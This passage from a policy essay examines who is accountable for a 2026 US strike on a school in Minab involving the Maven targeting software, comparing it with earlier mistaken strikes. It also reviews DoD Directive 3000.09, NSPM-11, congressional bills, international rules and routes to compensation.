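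Ten people might have found the school, since each would have had 100 of the 1,000 targets to check and the school was on public maps. One person could not have checked them all. The cuts removed a possible safeguard but did not create the error, because the wrong entry had also survived the years when the civilian-harm staff was at full strength. An article in Lawfare asked investigators to examine whether the cuts helped enable the attack. That is a fair question, but a criminal court is unlikely to answer it. Hegseth is a civilian, so Article 92 does not apply to him, and a prosecutor would struggle to connect a staffing decision in 2025 to the strike on one building in 2026.

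His accountability is therefore political. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that senators from both parties wrote a provision into the annual defence bill that would limit him to 25 per cent of his travel funds until he hands over the investigation and its supporting documents. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach him in September. Congress can demand an explanation and penalise him for refusing, but by the end of November it had not received one.

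### Palantir's answer

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company is plainly right about who entered the data, but its answer is less satisfying on what users could reasonably expect from the software. Bo points out that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt extra checks. If Maven had that function and Central Command did not switch it on, the command has to explain why. If Maven lacked it, whoever wrote the contract has to explain the omission.

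Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request safeguards for civilians when they buy AI tools, so they don't get them. Palantir can truthfully say it supplied what the Pentagon ordered. Crootof adds that military contractors are generally protected from product liability, so even if a defect were proven, the company might lose little except future business. Unless the contract promised such safeguards, responsibility returns to the officials who specified the system and to the commanders who assumed it had them without ever asking for them.

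### Kunduz, Kabul and an older mistake in Belgrade

Crootof thinks people arguing over AI are missing the main problem, a bad process for deciding what to hit. She finds the same fault in two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. On 29 August 2021 a drone in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family. Investigators did not blame an AI system comparable to Maven in either case.

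The Kunduz crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, and settled on the hospital because it seemed to match the description. They sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched those of a hospital on the list of protected sites. In Kabul, operators followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. An Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

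The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an even closer match. Just Security mentions it because the US reportedly relied on an outdated map.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | At least 42 | 10 | About 150 to 182 |
| Type of target | Chosen in advance | Chosen during a battle | Chosen during surveillance | Chosen in advance |
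| Official explanation | Within weeks | Redacted report after nearly seven months | Findings after about ten weeks | None after almost nine months |
| Discipline | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six people | 16 service members, including a general | None | None announced |
| Criminal charges | None | None | None | None announced |

The Kunduz penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand, and the military made condolence payments. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said the errors were not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. After the Kabul strike, the generals in charge recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice.

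These cases show that the lack of prosecutions after Minab is normal and has little to do with AI. The secrecy is unusual, but officials could make the political choice to withhold a finished report on any strike until after an election. The comparison can't cleanly isolate AI's effect, because the Minab strike also followed deep staff cuts and was part of a much larger opening attack. Time alone does not protect civilians, since the Kabul operators had eight hours to assess one car and still got it wrong.

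AI does seem to have changed two things. Work that used to take staff hours took minutes in Maven, so fewer people handled a bad entry before the strike. Some of the people involved also apparently believed that the software was checking the intelligence for them, which nobody in Belgrade or Kunduz could have believed. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error". The officers in Kunduz who failed to match the coordinates had at least been responsible for matching them, whereas each person at Minab could believe that the check was left to the database, the reviewers or Maven.

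Crootof is therefore right that blaming the software would let the Pentagon off too lightly. But nobody can discipline a process, so her argument helps with accountability only if investigators also name the people who made vetting optional, left the 2019 note in a separate system and decided to strike on old data. Crootof would compensate victims and give the military a reason to learn from accidents, rather than prosecute careless officers.

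### Would the new checks have stopped it?

The clearest change since the strike is in Maven, where Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and, in the words Erfan quotes, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Some targeting experts want to go further and automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps. Central Command's reforms are much less visible, and in July the senators were still asking for a plan to prevent a repeat.

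The school had been online for years, so a check of public maps would very probably have flagged it. Re-reviewing the intelligence would have worked only if Maven had access to the tool that held the 2019 note, or could at least compare the entry with a current image. Connecting the databases matters more than how capable the search software is, because any software that searches the same official database would find the site listed as a naval facility and confirmed as one at every review.

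If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew the target list was old and struck anyway, so they could have dismissed a better warning just as easily. A warning would have stopped this strike only if it had also put the target on hold until a named officer, outside the group under pressure to supply targets, signed a statement that the building was still military. The senators say the administration spent weeks planning, and at one site an hour, a single analyst could have checked the Minab block in a morning.

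## Government rules, and liability beyond criminal law

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy governs weapons, so it did not cover what went wrong in the Minab strike. The Tomahawks hit the building that Central Command had chosen. The mistake was in a database and in the way people checked it.

Rules like this one matter to accountability because they create duties. If a rule assigns a duty to a particular officer, a superior or a court-martial can punish that officer for neglecting it, even when nobody has committed a war crime. However, many rules on military AI describe responsibilities without specifying who holds them.

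### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Under it, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves the people who command and operate them able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each target. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how officials may approve one.

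Its other design requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or ask the operator for input. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. That rule might have helped the tactical director whose order to bring launchers to "ready" fired a Patriot missile in 2003. The relevant staff must be able to audit the weapon's data sources.

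How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not count. The fictional brigade's missiles are semi-autonomous at most, because the approving officer selected forty places. Its drones, which search an area for anything that looks like a radar, are autonomous.

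With some exceptions, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. An investigator would at least know who approved the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable provisions of last year's defence act.

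One exception to the senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. The best-documented fatal failures of supervised autonomy involved Patriot batteries in automatic mode, which fit that description. Such weapons would not need the senior review today, but the directive's other duties would still apply.

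The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a specialised field, must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. A commander who sent the drones into a town after tests in open desert would probably breach that duty. American military law generally reserves the charge of disobeying a regulation for rules that directly govern individual conduct, and much of the directive is too general to qualify. But a prosecutor could cite it to show that the commander had a duty, which a charge of dereliction requires.

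### Why Maven falls outside it

The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are "not weapon systems". On the usual reading, the last exclusion covers Maven.

Oddly, whether the directive covers software that nominates targets depends on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue possible targets to an operator or rank them. If a drone's onboard computer draws a box around the clinic and ranks it, the directive applies. If Maven does the same on a headquarters screen and an officer sends the coordinates to the drone, the directive applies to the drone but not to Maven.

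A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of a weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines "weapon system" to include a weapon's related equipment. More generally, Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the definitions.

Adding Maven to the list of covered systems would not be enough. The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The officers who approved the Minab strike intended to hit that building but misidentified it. A revised directive would also need to cover intentional attacks on misidentified targets, since this is the typical error of decision-support software.

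### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. Outsiders can therefore still judge the Pentagon only against the 2023 version.

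The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision may contain. It requires the new directive to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption, use of commercial technology, and systems that are reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, a requirement that a human on the loop could satisfy. The memorandum never mentions human judgment, and it refers to human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

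The memorandum includes a section on accountability, under which commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. But the obligations in that section concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans. A commander would be accountable under it for misusing AI to monitor people in the United States, but it does not mention killings such as those in Minab. The law of war still applies, since the memorandum elsewhere requires AI to comply with applicable laws. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court.

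Its definition of the chain of command is more useful. The chain is a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes to accomplish a lawful objective. Software cannot be part of such a chain, so each task a program generates should be traceable to an individual who had authority to order it. The White House also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems. That policy would be a natural place for rules on decision-support software, because it would not be limited to weapons.

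A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries because of the resulting anger. An adversary might therefore trigger such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Two of them explicitly covered decision-support systems, which the directive leaves out. He did not ask who would be accountable if the safeguards failed.

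Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability because it will not want weapons that fail. He may be right about weapons, but a targeting tool that produces many plausible targets can look reliable to its users for years, because a wrong nomination is harder to notice than a weapon that malfunctions. Horowitz also thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

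### What Congress has proposed

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. It would turn much of the directive into law and extend it from weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". Personnel would remain responsible for developing, deploying and using both weapons and these capabilities. The under secretary for research and engineering alone would verify each system before development and again, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before fielding. Each verification would last three years. Responsibility is easier to trace when one official signs instead of three, but this official's office is also responsible for developing new technology.

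One weakness of the bill as a rule for targeting software is that it could place such software in the lower of its two risk levels. For weapons, the level depends on danger to human life. For other AI capabilities, the higher level applies if the software uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the mission. A program that wrongly nominates one clinic in a thousand targets might meet neither condition.

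The second weakness is in the list of exceptions, which the drafters copied largely from the directive, including the one for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that this exempts Maven from the duties that the rest of the bill extends to AI capabilities. A court might reject that reading because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting that exception.

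The Senate Armed Services Committee incorporated much of this bill into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also took substantial parts of another bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Systems would have to enable commanders and operators to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would need:

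- supervision by human operators and a way to intervene or stop the system;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control; and
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The last two requirements would do more for accountability than the phrase about "ultimate" responsibility, which could refer either to the commander at the top, who set the pace, or to the last person to act, who is usually the operator. The draft names "commanders and operators" together, which leaves the choice to investigators, and earlier inquiries have tended to stop at the operator. A repository of near misses would make it difficult for a commander to claim ignorance of a known fault. The Arms Control Association points out that the office responsible for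 checking performance under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The Senate draft would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as essentially a ban, but it would be a weak one if the Pentagon decides which levels are appropriate.

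The House committee's draft would instead make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That description plainly covers Maven. But guidelines are weaker than statutory duties, and ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its statement *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House failed to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. A law that applied the Senate's duties to the software the House draft describes would be better than either draft.

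Congress has not yet settled the matter. A vote to take up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), and the House passed its version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released a version the same day. The headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests that the two chambers had not yet resolved all their differences.

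The procurement and research titles of the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, list autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a pilot programme on data security for AI, but no general rule on human responsibility. Last year's act placed AI provisions much later, around section 1535, so the Senate's wording could still appear in a later title, but that cannot be assumed.

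### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and want an initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if legislation does not come. The Senate Armed Services Committee said its June draft included permission for a similar command.

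Under Directive 3000.09, the armed services design and test a weapon and certify that its operators have the right training, while combatant commanders use it within the approved limits. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so one four-star officer might both develop the drones and command them. That officer could not blame a separate supplier for an unsuitable weapon or a separate user for ignoring its limits. But nobody outside the command would be responsible for telling the commander that a system was not ready.

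If other combatant commanders use the drones instead, the new command will add another handover. A regional commander whose drones hit a clinic could say that the Autonomous Warfare Command had certified them, and that command could reply that the regional commander chose the wrong place to use them. A revised directive should require both commanders to sign one document listing the limits on the drones' use and their known faults, much like Devitt's advance control directive.

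### Rules outside the United States

Rules from other governments and international bodies more often cover AI that does not fire a weapon, but few are detailed. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

| Rule | What it requires of the system | Who is responsible | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian defence AI policy, March 2026 | A record whenever accountability passes between officers | A named Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function | Covered |
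| NATO principles, 2021 | Traceability, reliability and a way to disengage it | Humans, but unspecified | Covered |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Compliance with international law at every stage | States | Covered |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Legal review of a new weapon or method | The state that acquires it | Disputed |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, drafts | Human judgement and control, with limits on use | States, through a human chain of command | Not covered |

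Australia's policy is the most useful of these to an investigator because it requires an accountable person to be named before anything goes wrong. However, the Accountable Officer for a "function" such as target recognition may have no say over how fast a brigade approves targets. The policy will work best if the pace of review also counts as a function, with the commander named as accountable for it. NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility" but let members decide who is responsible. This became more pressing in 2025, when NATO bought its own version of Maven, because officers from several countries may now handle the same target.

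The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea among the few states that voted against it. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. The Assembly also asked governments for their views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, and so put decision support on the UN's agenda. The resolution is not binding and imposes no duties on individuals.

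Article 36 requires any state party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Australia, China and Russia, but not the United States or Israel. American policy still requires legal reviews of weapons.

Software that only recommends targets fits better as part of a method of warfare than as a weapon, because an army that approves forty software nominations in an hour is fighting in a particular way. This reading would let the reviewing lawyer examine the procedure as well as the program. For example, the lawyer could find the software lawful if each target gets twelve minutes of review and an independent image, but unlawful if it gets ninety seconds and only a label. A commander who then allowed only ninety seconds per target would have ignored a written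 legal condition. States rarely publish their reviews, and the article does not specify how much a model must change before it counts as new.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. In 2019 all the members accepted guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They could agree partly because the principles do not specify which human is responsible. Since then a group of experts has worked on a more detailed text. Its drafts would require human judgement and control suited to the context, and limits on targets, duration and area.

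The group's mandate was to produce "elements of an instrument" ahead of a review conference in November 2026, so even full agreement would have left governments to negotiate the treaty itself. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. Its drafts describe weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator, so a treaty based on those drafts would not cover Maven.

The main military powers agree more on human responsibility than on what follows from it. China has proposed banning only weapons that combine several features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they start. A supervised weapon would fall outside such a ban even if its operator had only two seconds to intervene. Russia has said at the talks that the official who sets the system's task and orders its use is responsible, which clearly points to a commander, but it opposes a new treaty. Israel,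 like the United States, argues that existing law is sufficient. None of these positions includes a way to hold officials responsible for mistakes they honestly did not know about, which is the usual case with decision support.

### Making the state pay

A state may be liable even if no individual is guilty. Under the law of state responsibility, a state must make reparation when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. Its soldiers' conduct is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. The clinic's owners would not have to show which officer clicked, and the government could not blame the software, because its own forces chose to use it. The owners would still have to show a breach, and there may be none if the officer took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake.

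Victims usually cannot bring such a claim themselves. Their government has to bring it, in a court that has jurisdiction. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, relying on aviation treaties and a friendship treaty between the two countries. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families at Minab lack that route because the friendship treaty ended in 2019 and the aviation treaties do not protect schools. Suing in American courts is no easier, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

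Flight 655 also shows that an institution can pay compensation without holding a commander accountable. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command of the ship. The law does not require this outcome, because reparation can also include "satisfaction", such as an inquiry into the cause or disciplinary action against the people responsible. A government that negotiated for the Minab families could therefore ask for the investigation report and a decision about named officers along with the money. But it might not want to, since a settlement often suits both governments better than a public inquiry.

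### War torts

Since 2016, Crootof has proposed a more generous route to compensation, the "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court orders compensation, and a war tort would make a state pay for serious unlawful harm in war without proof that anyone committed a crime. She first developed the idea for autonomous weapons and later extended it to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would cover the honest and reasonable mistakes that state responsibility leaves out.

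The main advantage is that families would receive compensation without waiting for a prosecutor to prove intent that may not have existed. Courts would also face less pressure to stretch criminal law to cover careless officers. And if payment did not imply guilt, armed forces might admit mistakes sooner.

Crootof also expects the cost to encourage care. Suppose that the hypothetical cell that wrongly approves 200 targets a day could halve that number by adding twenty reviewers, that each wrong strike killed one civilian, and that the state paid about $250,000 for each death, the average for Flight 655. Each day, the extra reviewers would save the state $25 million and might cost $20,000.

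This incentive works only if the person who controls the pace also feels the cost. At the Flight 655 average, compensation for 156 deaths at Minab would come to about $39 million. The defence bill for fiscal 2027 authorises $1.141 trillion, so the payment would equal about 18 minutes of spending at that rate, or less than 40 minutes after allowing for inflation since 1996. No general would notice if the Treasury paid, but if the money came out of Central Command's own budget, the commander would have to explain the loss. However, a command might then try harder to avoid counting the dead.

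War torts could also weaken the search for the person responsible. A tribunal that does not need to find fault has no reason to ask who allowed ninety seconds per target. A better version would pay the families promptly, then separately publish a finding on which decisions caused the harm and who made them. Crootof's own aim of learning from accidents requires such a finding, because the army would learn only what the harm cost from the payment alone.

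### Discipline without a crime

Administrative discipline is the most direct way to hold the commander accountable, because a superior does not have to prove a crime. In the clinic case, a superior could remove the commander from command of the brigade because the pace was reckless, even if no subordinate had committed a war crime and the software had worked as its designers described.

The practical question is whether states that pay tend to spare their officers. Five American cases do not show a clear pattern.

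| Strike | Payment to families | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | $61.8 million, after eight years | None |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | $4.5 million, including the injured | One CIA officer dismissed, six people reprimanded |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | About $6,000 for each death | 16 service members |
| Kabul, 2021 | Offered, but amount not published | None |
| Minab, 2026 | None announced | None announced |

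No one was disciplined in the case with the largest payment, but the Belgrade case led to both compensation and discipline. Diplomatic pressure probably explains a good deal of the variation, and five cases cannot prove much, but they do suggest that compensation need not replace individual accountability.

Discipline is weak because it depends on the superior. A general who demanded more targets is unlikely to punish a colonel for producing them too quickly, since the colonel could cite the general's own instructions in defence. The head of Central Command answers to Hegseth, whose cuts to the civilian-harm staff may feature in the Minab report. Superiors can also decide against discipline without giving reasons. When a strike has killed civilians, Congress could require a named official to sign and explain each such decision and send it to the committees that oversee the armed forces. The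 official could still protect a friend, but the committees would have a signed explanation.

### Suing the supplier

Families might also sue the company that made the software. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected claims by relatives of people killed on Flight 655 against the government and several companies that had helped build Aegis. The court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat, even if it does so by mistake. Aegis was an early command system that presented targets to a human for approval, so the ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone who sues the maker of Maven.

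The US Supreme Court recognised a second defence for contractors in 1988, in a case about a military helicopter. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to it but not to the government. This defence fits a custom-built weapon better than a commercial language model, because no official specified how the model should distinguish a clinic from a radar. The White House wants the military to use more commercial AI, which may leave suppliers more exposed to liability, although the 1992 reasoning could still protect them when the harm occurs in combat.

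Supplier liability would give companies a reason to fix defects, which they can do better than any brigade. But it could also divert attention from the commander. A jury might listen to weeks of testimony about training data without learning who set the review time, and the armed forces would be content to let the company take the blame. If the company and the state each paid damages according to their part in the error, the company could pay for the false label and the state for the ninety-second review time, while the commander faced discipline.

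The condition about warnings is the most useful part of the present law. A company that wants protection must tell the government what it knows about the product's faults, and the warning can then be evidence of what officials knew. This helps only if the warning reaches people outside the procurement office, so the armed forces should send each one to every commander who uses the system and require a signature on receipt.

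NSPM-11 could serve the same purpose, because it requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system its forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wrote this rule after the dispute with Anthropic to prevent suppliers from interfering, but it also means that an official has to approve each significant update. If a new version begins to label clinics as radars, an investigator can ask that official what tests the update passed, and ask the commander why the brigade kept using it.
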